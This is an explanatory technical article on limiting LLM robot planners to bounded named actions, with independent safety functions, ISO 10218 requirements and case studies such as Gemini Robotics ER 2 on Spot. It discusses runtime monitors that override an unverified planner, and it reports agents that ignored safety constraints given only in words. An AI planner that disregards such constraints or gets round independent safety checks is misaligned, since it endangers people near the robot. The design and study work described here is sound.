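# Bounded High-Level Action Interfaces for Robots: Keeping AI Planners Away from Motor Control and Safety Firmware

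## How control of a robot is divided, and the reasons given for it

A bounded high-level action interface connects an AI planner to a robot and lets it choose only from a fixed set of named actions, such as "go to the dock" or "pick up this box". The planner, often a large language model, works out what the robot should do next. Motion software turns the chosen action into paths and joint positions, and drive firmware, the embedded code that runs each motor, controls current, torque and speed. The robot also has safety functions alongside these layers, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. A function is a safety function if its failure would directly raise the risk of injury.

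Engineers separated planning from motion control long before language models existed. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) lists robustness, modularity and reuse as the benefits. The planning layer used to be a program that its author could read line by line, but now it is often a neural network whose answer to a given request nobody can know in advance.

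### From an instruction to a motor current

Suppose someone tells a wheeled robot with one arm to bring the box to the bench. The planner receives the instruction, a description of the scene and a list of actions it may request. It replies with an action from the list, such as `pick_up(box_2)`, and later with `go_to(bench)` and `place(bench)`, without specifying any joint or motor commands.

*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of this kind built on a UR3e, a small arm from Universal Robots. A language model lists the sub-tasks, and a second component matches each one to a ready-made call in ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. MoveIt 2, a motion-planning package, then calculates the joint angles that would bring the gripper to the object (inverse kinematics), searches for a collision-free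 path and produces a trajectory, which is a timed list of joint positions.

The manufacturer's code takes over from there. According to *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* (2026), a modern arm comes with an embedded servo loop that controls torque and compensates for gravity. The loop compares each joint's actual position with its planned position and corrects the motor current, usually a thousand or more times a second. The transistors that power the motor turn on and off even faster.

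The published rates for the layers come from different machines. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports them for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and *WB-WAM* (2026) for the Unitree G1, a humanoid. A survey, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), gives ranges for designs that pair a slow model with a fast one, and an article in the trade magazine Machine Design discusses motor drives for humanoids. One hertz (Hz) is once per second.

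| Layer | Rate | System |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | one step in about 7 seconds | UR3e arm, Sangchai and colleagues |
| Planner | about 1 Hz | language model for the Go2, *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* |
| Planner | 7–10 Hz | small vision-language models, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* |
| Motion software | 10 Hz, then 50 Hz | intermediate planner and movement policy of the Go2, *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* |
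| Motion software | 50 Hz | tracking policy of the G1, *WB-WAM* |
| Commands at the joints | 200 Hz and 500 Hz | Go2 and G1 respectively |
| Power stage of the drive | 10,000–20,000 Hz | humanoid drives, Machine Design |

A controller like the G1's sends 3,500 commands to the motors in the seven seconds that the UR3e system spends on one step. The boundaries between the middle rows are not sharp, because learned networks on the legged robots do much of what a path planner does on an arm.

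If somebody steps in front of the robot while it carries the box, a laser scanner signals a safety controller, which stops the drives. The controller may use safe torque off, which prevents a motor from producing torque, or it may brake first. Either way, the aim is a safe state, a condition the robot can enter and stay in without injuring anyone. The planner takes no part in the stop, so the stop works the same way whether or not the plan was sensible. At most, the planner is told afterwards that its action ended early.

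Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes where safety controllers can go. It explains an edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, under which no single fault may cause the loss of a safety function and the robot must stay in a safe state until someone corrects the fault. Designers meet this requirement with two channels. In the simplest layout, the channels run on two separate safety controllers alongside the processors for computing and communication. Texas Instruments also accepts layouts in which one of those main processors hosts one channel, or each hosts one. A separate safety controller is therefore not essential, but a design without one must get the same independence another way.

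Safety engineers usually think of safety functions as an addition to normal control. Lundteigen (2026), in the university text *Functional Safety*, describes them as "built on top" to deal with dangerous situations that normal control does not handle adequately. But she adds that where safety depends on a control function that works all the time, as it does in much machinery, that function itself falls under the safety standards. A speed limit on a robot arm is one such function, because it has to hold during every ordinary movement.

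### What makes an action bounded

A bounded action has six parts. Take `go_to` as the example, with invented numbers:

- a name from a closed list, to which the planner cannot add;
- typed parameters: the destination must be a place on the robot's map, the speed a number in metres per second;
- limits on the parameters: a speed between 0.1 and 0.8;
- preconditions: the arm is folded and the robot knows its position;
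- a time limit: after 60 seconds the motion software halts the wheels;
- a result, again from a closed list: arrived, blocked, timed out or refused.

Published definitions cover different parts of this list. In *A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics*, a design proposal with a test protocol but no results, Liang calls the planner's request a contract. Each contract contains a sequence of pairs (*p*, *θ*), where *p* is a primitive that the robot's control system has registered and *θ* holds its parameters, with units and permitted ranges. Software then checks whether the request has the right form, whether this robot offers the primitive, and whether every value is in range. `go_to(bench, 3.0)` would pass the form check but fail the range check.

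Preconditions come from classical AI planning. *SLoSa* (2026) gives every action *a* preconditions Pre(*a*) and effects Eff(*a*), and a plan is executable when each action's preconditions hold at the point where that action is taken. The paper treats safety as an additional requirement on the whole course of the plan, so a plan can be executable and reach its goal but still be unsafe.

Designers most easily neglect the part of the interface that reports an action's result. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), argues that an interface should tell the planner when it can use a skill, what conditions the skill requires and how to recognise that execution has finished. The survey also notes that a stop request does not guarantee that the robot has stopped. A planner that assumes the robot has stopped once the request is sent may order the next movement while the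 previous one is still running.

A raw motor command, by contrast, might call for three newton-metres of torque at joint four for the next millisecond. It has no natural end, and whether it is harmless depends on what every other joint is doing at that instant. The motion software turns one `pick_up` into thousands of such commands.

Free-form code lies between the two. The model writes a program that calls perception and motion routines, and even if each routine has limits, the program can combine them through loops and arithmetic in ways that no list specifies in advance. Sangchai and colleagues prevent this by letting their model select only from a finite set of pre-verified tools. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) allows free-form code and sets the boundary at a lower level, where a separate platform handles everything whose correctness must not depend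 on the model. The platform applies its limits to every movement request, whether from a ready-made tool or from code the model has just written, and runs the time-sensitive loops, such as the one that detects a stalled motor.

The looser arrangement has some advantages. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, achieved an average success rate of 22.48 percent across 42 simulated tasks when directing the gripper from camera images, against 19.34 percent for the best of the trained robot policies they compare. All the rates are low, but the general model had no training for those tasks. Bounded actions also lose information between the planner and the lower layers. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* notes that a text command is the most legible thing a planner can pass to a lower layer, but that it carries little information about position and none about contact or timing.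 Liang concedes that a simple library of primitives may not cover soft objects, liquids or complicated two-handed work.

People most often confuse a bounded action with a safety function, because both contain limits. The planner starts a bounded action, while a safety function acts on what the machine is physically doing, regardless of who or what commanded the motion. In the example above, ordinary software compares the requested speed with 0.8 metres per second. If that software crashes, or a later update removes the comparison, it cannot guarantee that the wheels stay below that speed. A limit is safety-rated only if it has been designed and assessed to a functional safety standard for a stated reliability. Checks in ordinary software have not gone through that process, even when their limits are sensible.

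Users of the UR3e system can halt the arm by saying "STOP". Sangchai and colleagues measured an average delay of 1.41 seconds, which they present as evidence that safety stays independent of the planner. The command bypasses the language model, but it depends on a microphone, a speech-recognition service and ordinary ROS 2 messages, any of which can fail silently. An arm moving at half a metre per second would also travel about 70 centimetres during the average delay. The spoken command is convenient, but the arm still needs an emergency stop.

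### Performance level and safety integrity level

Engineers use two scales to specify how reliable a safety function has to be. Performance level (PL), from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, is a discrete level for the ability of a control system's safety-related parts to perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions, according to the definition quoted by the components maker IDEC. Safety integrity level (SIL), from IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, has four steps, SIL 1 to SIL 4. A risk analysis determines which SIL a function needs.

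Both scales rest partly on the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the safety function from working when someone needed it, even if nobody is near the robot at the time and no accident follows. Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* lists five levels, from PL a, which averages one dangerous failure every 10,000 to 100,000 hours, to PL e, which averages one every 10 million to 100 million hours.

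The important levels for industrial robots are PL d and SIL 2, which both cover rates from one dangerous failure per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) to one per million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour). According to Texas Instruments, ISO 10218-1 as it stood in 2022 accepted either level, provided that a single fault could not disable the safety function. At the higher failure rate, one robot running day and night would lose a given safety function about once in 114 years on average. A fleet of a thousand such robots would have one such failure about every six weeks.

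Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* explain that a performance level (PL) depends on the structure of the circuit, how much of it the system can test automatically, the quality of the components and protection against one cause disabling both channels, as well as on a low failure rate. An engineer can therefore translate a PL into a SIL but cannot infer the PL from the SIL, even though PL d and SIL 2 cover the same range of failure rates.

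The failure rate describes hardware better than software. A manufacturer can count how often relays wear out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and takes effect whenever a particular input triggers it. Lundteigen classes such mistakes as systematic faults, which reliability calculations cannot always include. The standard handles them mainly through requirements on how people specify, write, review and test the code.

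### The argument for keeping the planner out

The usual argument for the split is that planners are slow, their output varies, and nobody can assign them a dangerous-failure rate, whereas small, fixed code can be analyzed. On this view, engineers should rely on that code for protection, and can then replace the planner without assessing the code again. Each step in the argument needs an assumption, and some of these assumptions are much more likely to hold than others.

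According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, each call to GPT-6 Astra takes tens of seconds, and by the time the arm moves, the plan is based on a scene that has already changed. If the call is the only feedback loop, the robot cannot respond to a slipping object until the next round of reasoning. A language model can also answer the same request differently on two occasions, so one successful run does not guarantee the next. Both are reasons to have something else handle fast reactions. This assumes that those reactions do not require the planner's knowledge. Catching a slipping box hardly does, but deciding whether to drop it when a child reaches underneath might.

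The same survey also describes small neural networks that act 120 to 200 times a second beneath a slower planner, and some companies let a network command the joints directly. Keeping these networks away from the safety functions therefore needs a reason other than slowness.

The failure rate is hard to measure with a small test. In the speech-recognition trial on the UR3e system, three people each said "Stop" and the software recognised the word each time. A recogniser that catches the word only 37 percent of the time would also get all three right about one time in twenty, so these three results are not enough to rule out so poor a recogniser with 95 percent confidence.

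The same reasoning works for hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that this chance falls to 5 percent:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = 3.0 / λ (to two figures).

For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d and SIL 2, *T* is about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running continuously would need about 342 years to reach that total. If one dangerous failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

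Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* derives the same formula from the chi-squared distribution to explain a table in IEC 61508-7. The table requires 30 million hours for SIL 2, ten times as many, because it uses the strict end of the range. The company suggests one possible reason is that the component under test may be only one part of a safety function and should account for only a tenth of the permitted failures.

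A thousand robots running around the clock can collect three million hours in 125 days, rather than the 342 years one robot would need. It is harder to justify the assumption that the failure rate λ is constant. Analog Devices notes that software failures depend on the errors in the code, where those errors are, and the inputs and their sequence, and not really on time. Three million hours without a dangerous failure in a warehouse are therefore weak evidence of safety in a kitchen, and the standard requires an analysis of any difference between the old and new operating environments. Hours collected with one version of a planner also don't automatically count for the next. Someone also has to notice every dangerous failure, and users report glitches unevenly.

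Formally proving a planner safe is infeasible with current tools when one large model handles images, language and safety-critical decisions together, according to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026). Instructing the planner to act safely is no substitute for such a proof. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) tested agents that could already complete their tasks and gave them safety constraints in words only. Stored skills raised task success without making execution safer. The agents took a constraint into account mostly when no stored skill was available and they had to plan a movement from scratch. A stronger model did not help, as GPT-6 Astra with stored skills and no further protection was the least safe combination in the comparison.

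The premise that no failure rate is available for a large planner holds today, but testing alone cannot easily give conventional safety software a rate either. That software earns its grade through a controlled development process and analysis, and a large planner currently has no accepted equivalent. The assumption is that none will appear soon, though history gives some reason for caution. Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s many safety professionals doubted whether programmable controllers could replace hard-wired relays, because software was opaque, easy to change and able to hide faults for years. Methods improved, and IEC 61508 followed in 1998. A planner with billions of learned parameters is a much harder case than a program of that period, though the objections are recognisably the same.

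Small code is analysable mainly because it uses little information. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* divides a robot's input into a camera image, a task described in words and a short list of measurements, such as distances from a laser sensor. Choosing which object to approach requires the image and the words. Checking whether driving forward would cause a collision requires only the measurements, so a small separate component can do it, and engineers can verify that component.

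Liang proposes a mathematical filter of this kind, similar to runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides an unverified controller. The safe region is the set of robot states *x* where every function *h*(*x*) ≥ 0; one such function might be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. At each instant, the filter looks for the control signal closest to the requested one that keeps the robot inside this region. The accompanying proposition holds if the robot starts inside the region, the model of its dynamics is good enough, the measurements arrive in time and some permitted control signal satisfies all the constraints. Obstacles that the sensors miss do not appear in *h*, so the filter does not account for them.

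The argument's weakest assumption is that the dangers show up in quantities small code can measure. Such code can measure speed, force and distance, but not a semantic hazard, one that depends on what objects and actions mean. If the box for the bench holds an open bottle of acid, the robot can tip it while staying within every joint and distance limit. Manufacturers' tests do not solve this problem, since *A general-purpose safe manipulator planning framework for diverse environments without retraining* finds that the supplied functions are reliable for single motions but offer no guarantee for the whole mission. The split protects people much better from a robot that moves too fast or comes too close than from one that carries out the wrong task within its limits.

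Dividing control this way is commercially attractive because the planner can be replaced without reassessing the safety code, and planners change far more often than safety controllers do. This works only if the original safety assessment did not rely on the planner's behavior and the new planner cannot alter the safety settings. If the assessors had accepted a weaker speed limit because the old planner never drove near people, their reasoning would no longer hold with a new planner, even though the safety code had not changed.

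Even then, the robot as a whole may need a new risk assessment, the documented analysis of a machine's hazards in its intended use. Safety functions are based on this assessment, and a more capable planner tends to change the use. The integrator, the firm that combines the robot with its tools and workplace and is responsible for the safety of the whole, may have assessed a robot that carries closed boxes between two benches. If the next planner can also have it fetch knives, the emergency stop is as reliable as before, but the assessment that it was sufficient is out of date.

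## Gemini Robotics ER 2 and Spot: a planner that acts by calling declared functions

Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") is a planner for robots that Google DeepMind released on 30 July 2026. It accepts text, images, video and sound but produces only text, so it cannot move anything by itself. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers declare a robot's controls to the model as tools. A tool may be a navigation function, an arm movement or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. ER 2 requests a call to a tool, and other software executes it.

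### Connecting the model to a robot

Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*, sets out three steps. First, the developer declares each action with a name, a description and a list of parameters. Second, the developer's program opens an internet session with the model and keeps it open for the whole task, sending camera frames, text or sound as they arrive. Third, the program runs a loop that waits for the model's messages. When the model selects an action, the loop receives the function's name and arguments, runs the matching robot command and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step.

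Google's example declares one action, `navigate`, which takes the name of a waypoint. The declaration marks the action as blocking, so the model waits for the robot to arrive before choosing the next action. Google requires this setting for all physical actions.

The example has three of the six parts of a bounded action: a name, a typed parameter and a bare result. The waypoint can be any string, and there is no speed limit, precondition or time limit. The function that should drive the robot is a placeholder that prints the request and always returns "success". Google tells developers to replace it with commands for their own robot. That is reasonable, since Google cannot know which robot they will use, but it leaves nearly all of the bounding to them. If a developer connected a real robot and kept the fixed reply, the planner would receive "success" even if the robot was stuck in a doorway.

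The model does not respond to video alone, so the program sends a "heartbeat" once a second, containing the latest camera frame and a short text question about whether the current step is going well or has finished. Google advises developers to keep the heartbeat running while the robot moves, so that the model can detect a slipping grasp. The placeholder in the example is an ordinary Python function, and the program runs one task at a time, so replacing the placeholder with a 30-second drive would stop the heartbeat until the drive ended. To prevent this, the developer has to run the robot command in a separate task or thread.

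Hansen and Xu report two results from the company's own tests of how well ER 2 follows an action on video. The model sorted frames into five levels of progress with 57.4 percent accuracy. It found the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That timing may be good enough for deciding when to begin the next step, but it is poorly suited to stopping a pour, since a nearly full cup can overflow in a second.

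### The Spot demonstrations

Spot is a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that can carry an arm. For the launch of ER 2, Google had it fetch a popcorn snack when asked in ordinary language. ER 2 called Spot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement, and Google published the code. A third-party guide, Agentpedia's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), describes how the code is organised. A server holds the session with the model, and a dispatcher matches each requested tool to a method in an adapter written for that robot. Spot's adapter connects to services for navigation, manipulation and cameras. The same server can run Tinybot, a simple pan-and-tilt device, through a different adapter.

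The planner's side of the interface therefore stays much the same whatever is on the other side. Hansen and Xu even tested ER 2 with a person operating the robot remotely in place of a VLA.

Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes an earlier demonstration in more detail. The demonstration, which grew out of a 2025 hackathon, used the older model ER 1.5 to have Spot tidy shoes and soda cans in a living room. The engineers limited the model to five kinds of action: moving between locations, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. A short script translated each request into calls to Spot's programming interface, while Spot's own software controlled the legs, the route and the grasp.

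The engineers had to revise the tool descriptions. "Take a picture" was too brief to produce the behavior they wanted, so they added that the model should start with the gripper camera on arrival and that the front cameras sit too low to show raised surfaces. This is only advice, so Spot takes a useless picture if the model doesn't follow it. The scripts also contained actual checks. When the model called for a pickup while Spot's gripper was full, the tool returned a message that Spot could not do it. This check works regardless of how the model behaves. Boston Dynamics calls the demonstration an experimental step, not a hardened application.

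### One call from request to result

An invented function shows what a developer would have to add to Google's example. It lets a robot arm pull open a drawer:

```
open_drawer(drawer, distance_cm, force_n)

drawer        a drawer on the robot's map
distance_cm   a number from 5 to 40
force_n       a number from 5 to 40 (newtons)

preconditions gripper empty, drawer within reach
time limit    15 seconds
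results       opened, stalled, timed out, cancelled, refused
```

Suppose the planner requests `open_drawer("drawer_2", 25, 30)`, which means pulling the drawer out 25 centimetres with at most 30 newtons of force, about enough to lift three kilograms.

1. The schema check compares the request with the declared form. It has the name of a drawer and two numbers, so it passes. A distance of "wide" would fail.
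2. The range check compares the numbers with their limits, and both are inside them. This check also catches some mistakes with units. A planner that thought in metres would send 0.25 and one that thought in millimetres would send 250, and the software would refuse both.
3. The precondition check looks at the robot's current state. The drawer has to exist on the map and the gripper has to be empty. The check should also consider how far the drawer is already open, because two permitted pulls of 40 centimetres could take it off its rails.
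4. The motion software plans a path to the handle, closes the gripper and pulls. It has to pass the 30-newton limit to a controller that measures or estimates force. Otherwise the limit has no effect on the pull.
5. During the pull, the motion software reports progress, for example "12 of 25 cm". The arm's joint sensors supply this figure, so the planner does not have to estimate it from video.
6. If someone cancels the action, the motion software brakes, opens the gripper and replies "cancelled at 14 cm", but only once the arm is still.
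7. If the drawer jams, the function ends with a failure message such as "stalled at 8 cm, force limit reached".

After that message, the planner might try pulling harder with `open_drawer("drawer_2", 25, 90)`. This request passes the schema check, because 90 is a number, but fails the range check. The software returns "refused: force_n is 90, maximum is 40" and the arm does not move. The planner can then ask a person for help or look for the object elsewhere. If the software returned only "error", the planner might send the same request again.

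With ER 2, all of these steps belong in the developer's code, between the model's request and the robot's reply. Google's example handles text and tool calls but has no command for cancelling a movement. Since the model waits during a blocking call, the developer needs a way to cancel without the model, such as a button, a sensor or the time limit. Sangchai and colleagues do part of this on their UR3e arm by sending long-running commands as ROS 2 actions, a message type that carries feedback while the command runs.

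### Object names in, trajectories out

Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, built and tested a system with most of these checks. It controls a UFactory 850 arm at Imperial College London. The planner, a general language model called Claude Sonnet 4, connects to the arm through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering tools to language models.

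To pour water, the planner names a target such as `cup_B` and supplies a tilt angle and a duration, but never a pose, joint position or trajectory. The software checks the form of the call and the ranges of its numbers, and then whether the named object is in the current scene. A prepared template expands each accepted call into stages, which for `pick` are approach, grasp, lift and retreat. The motion software then runs the whole movement in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and sends it to the arm only if the arm can reach every point without a collision.

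When an instruction is unclear, the planner has no access to movement tools until it has identified the target. For example, if someone asks for coffee in "the cup" and there are two cups, the planner may query the scene or ask the user which one they mean. If the target remains unclear, the task stops.

Hong and colleagues ran four pouring tasks of increasing difficulty, ten times each, and counted a trial as a success if the material reached the right container and the arm returned the source container. They compared the full system with a hand-written script and with the same language model choosing its own order of steps. They also removed two recovery features from the full system: a safe pose the arm returns to between risky stages, and the ability to retry after a failure.

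| Task | Full system | Script | Model orders the steps | No safe pose | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pour | 80% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Several sources | 70% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Several materials | 80% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 10% |
| Cluttered scene | 60% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 72.5% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each trial counts for ten percentage points, so the script's lead on the easiest task comes from a single pour. The means are more informative. The model succeeded in 29 of 40 trials when a template fixed the order of steps, and in 19 of 40 when it chose the order itself. Its main contribution in these tasks was working out which objects the user meant. Retrying made the largest difference because many failures were temporary. For example, the motion software might find no reachable grasp on the first attempt but find one on the next.

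These results measure task success and provide little evidence about safety. Every version with a language model kept the schema check and the collision check, so the experiment cannot show how many dangerous movements those checks prevented. In a further test, the arm successfully moved fruit into a bowl in nine of ten trials. In the other trial, it hit something on its way to the fruit because the system had misjudged the position of an object near the edge of the camera's view. The movement had passed the collision check, which used a scene model with the object in the wrong place. Hong and colleagues also acknowledge that their system has no feedback during execution, so if somebody moves a cup after the check, the arm continues with the old plan.

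### Choosing the actions

Language models began choosing among fixed robot skills with SayCan, which Google researchers presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022). The language model scored how useful each skill would be for the instruction, and a second learned function scored how likely the robot was to succeed at it in its current situation. The robot then performed the skill with the highest combined score. Designers of later systems still have to decide how many actions to offer, how large each one should be, and how much freedom its parameters allow.

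A short list of actions is easier to test. With five actions there are 625 possible sequences of four steps, and with twenty there are 160,000, before counting parameters. But the robot cannot do anything the list leaves out. Spot could tidy a room with its five kinds of action but could not have wiped a table. Adding a skill also takes work. To move from a pouring task to one with fruit, Hong and colleagues had to write a new tool schema and a new motion template, though the planner and the checks stayed the same.

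Large actions such as `pick` prevent the planner from lifting before it has grasped. They also rule out methods that the actions' author did not think of, such as sliding a flat plate to the edge of the table to grip it. Small actions such as "turn 30 degrees" allow more methods, but the planner has to combine the movements correctly.

The same trade-off applies to parameters. With a limit of 40 newtons, the robot cannot open stiff drawers. If the developer raises it to 90, the robot opens more drawers but also pulls harder when it has gripped the wrong thing. Separate limits for drawers and refrigerator doors would help, provided the robot can reliably tell them apart. Narrow limits sometimes barely reduce what a robot can do. Hong and colleagues used the same restricted pouring motion for water, coffee beans and eggs, and still succeeded in eight of ten trials with several materials.

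Developers can also let the planner write code. In June 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* suggested combining the model's spatial reasoning with code generation that calls a robot's functions. A program can repeat a wiping motion until a sensor reading changes, without running the model each time. A planner limited to single calls must reason again before every pass, but the developer can inspect each request before the robot moves.

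Sangchai and colleagues tried an approach between these two. Their language model describes the problem in PDDL, a formal planning language, and a conventional solver finds the sequence of steps. The engineers defined the robot's possible actions by hand. If the description contains an impossible goal, the solver finds no plan and the arm stays still. The solver cannot detect when an achievable goal differs from what the user wanted, so the user reviews the plan before the arm carries it out.

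A limited action interface can also make a robot slower. *HITCH* (2026) reports that a humanoid whose planner acts through such an interface moves more slowly than one controlled by a network sending commands at high frequency. The planner also often moves the robot to get a better view before committing to an action. To allow for this, the experiments gave each task 45 seconds of simulated time on one benchmark and 60 on another. The specially trained planners, working without a separate reasoning step, averaged 15 to 21 seconds per successful run on the first benchmark and 21 to 27 on the second.

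### A planner that never has to keep its balance

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation whether capable language models do well when other software handles movement. Nine general models were each given a humanoid body and eight skills with parameters, including walking, turning, climbing stairs and sitting down. Every half second, each model received the view from the body's camera and chose a skill. A motion generator produced the movement, and the simulator prevented falls but kept walls, gravity and collisions.

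The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. The model has to find an object and walk to it, and in 597 of the episodes it also has to sit on it. The best model, Gemini 3.1, completed the sitting task in 16.8 percent of those 597 episodes, compared with 3.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 1.5 percent for Claude 4.8. ER 2 was not among the nine models tested, so these figures don't measure its performance.

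The models' main problem was working out where their own body was. They were fairly good at recognising the target once it came into view, and the body moved an average of 97 to 99 percent of the requested step or turn, although it fell short on stairs. Across all nine models, 68 percent of the episodes in which the model found the target ended without it reaching the target and stopping. In 30 percent of these failures, the model signalled arrival while still more than 20 centimetres away, and in 20 percent it had arrived but kept walking. In another 14 percent, it kept commanding forward steps while stuck against an obstacle.

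The models did no better at sitting. Of the 726 episodes in which a model reached a seat and stopped, 513 failed. In 58 percent of those failures, the body sat down where there was nothing to sit on, which would probably have made a real humanoid fall over.

Siyao and colleagues acknowledge that the interface contributed to the failures, because the models received camera images and a text history of their own decisions but no signal for contact or body position. A `walk` action that returned "blocked" would have indicated the problem to a stuck model. Spot's planner similarly has an easier job because it passes a place name to Spot's navigation software, which determines when the robot has arrived. Larger actions can hide a planner's poor sense of position, but only in tasks that somebody has prepared them for.

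HumanCLAW does have one check before each movement: a verifier, made up of short prompts to a model, which may replace the proposed skill, for example if the body is about to sit with no seat behind it. When Siyao and colleagues removed the verifier in a smaller test of 100 episodes, the success rate fell from 27 percent to 2 percent for reaching the target and from 18.9 percent to zero for sitting. Collisions also fell, from 41.4 to 33.2 percent of steps, though the episodes were much shorter. The test therefore gives no evidence that the verifier made the body's movements safer.

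### What the terms of use leave to the builder

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model "for safety-critical applications or work". This includes healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The card also tells users to exercise discretion before using the model in production, commercial or public settings.

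How much this rules out depends on what counts as the application. If it means the whole robot, the ban covers almost any machine strong enough to hurt someone or break something, however good its emergency stop is. If it means the job given to the model, a developer may use ER 2 to choose tasks as long as nobody's safety depends on its choices. Google's developer guide suggests warehouse work as a use, which fits the second reading better, since a warehouse robot can easily damage property. The card leaves this unclear, so a company planning a product would need to ask Google.

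On either reading, the builder cannot count the model as part of a safety function. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby, but the builder still needs something else to protect that person. The robot has to remain safe if the model's answer is wrong, late or missing. In `open_drawer`, the range check handles an excessive force, and the 15-second limit ends the pull even if the internet connection fails halfway. Agentpedia recommends that a lost session always lead to a stop or a safe hold.

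The builder also has to expect the model to change. According to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the company deprecated the previous version, ER 1.6, on 31 August 2026, 32 days after releasing ER 2. Users can upgrade by replacing the model's name in their code. The 40-newton limit on the drawer would still apply after an upgrade, but tool descriptions like those Boston Dynamics refined by trial and error would need retesting, since the new model may respond to the same words differently.

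## An industrial robot arm under ISO 10218:2025: what a safety certificate covers

The terms of use for Gemini Robotics ER 2 make whoever builds the robot responsible for physical safety. For industrial arms, the builder can follow ISO 10218, a dedicated standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 sets requirements for the robot and is written for its manufacturer, while part 2 covers the finished installation and is written for the integrator. New editions of both parts replaced the 2011 editions in February 2025.

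In a hypothetical example, an arm lifts one-kilogram plastic housings from a conveyor and sets them on a bench, where a person packs them. No fence separates the person from the arm. A laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm, and a language model decides which housing to move next.

### Safety functions and ways of stopping

The arm in this example has five safety functions:

| Function | What sets it off | Effect |
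|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | someone presses a button | all dangerous movement ends |
| Protective stop | the scanner detects a person too close | the movement that endangers the person ends |
| Safe torque off (STO) | a stop command, or a fault in the drive | the motors can no longer produce torque |
| Safely limited speed | the arm exceeds a set speed | the arm stops |
| Force limiting | the arm presses on something too hard | the arm stops |

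Most stops end in Safe Torque Off (STO). A motor turns only while transistors switch current through its windings in the right order. STO blocks the signals to those transistors, regardless of what the planner, the motion software or the rest of the drive firmware commands. STO does not slow a moving arm or hold it up against gravity, so mechanical brakes in the joints have to do both.

For safely limited speed, the safety controller calculates the arm's actual speed from position sensors in the joints, independently of the motion software.

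IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by whether and when the motors lose power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once, so only the joint brakes stop the arm, and it may leave its planned path. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the arm, usually along its path, and cuts their power once it is still. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to brake, but leaves the power on so that they hold the arm in place.

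An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a protective stop, because the arm can continue as soon as the person steps back. A category 2 stop also needs a safety function called monitored standstill, which cuts the power if the arm moves while stopped.

### How two channels find their own faults

Pressing an emergency stop button typically opens two contacts, each wired to its own channel. If one contact has welded shut, the other channel still stops the arm. The safety controller detects the mismatch between the channels and blocks a restart until someone repairs the button.

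A fault can also develop in a channel while it is not in use. To find such faults, the controller sends test pulses down each line, interrupting the signal too briefly for the drive to react. If a pulse does not arrive at the other end, the line may have a short circuit. Feedback lines confirm that each output switches off, and the two processors compare their results. Some faults still go undetected, and several of them together may disable the safety function in a Category 3 design, the two-channel structure that ISO 13849-1 describes and most robots use.

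A second channel helps most when it fails independently of the first. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average, and a daily test finds the failure. If the failures are independent, both channels are out of action together about once in 400 million hours. If 2 percent of the failures hit both channels, for instance through a shared power supply, those shared failures disable the function once in five million hours, about eighty times as often. For this reason, the two-controller safety layout that Texas Instruments describes gives each controller its own data, clock and power paths.

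### What the 2025 edition requires

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions chapter by chapter. Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II, and its safety functions need PL d or SIL 2. The arm in the example moves at one metre per second, so it is in Class II. The vast majority of industrial robots are also in Class II, according to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee.

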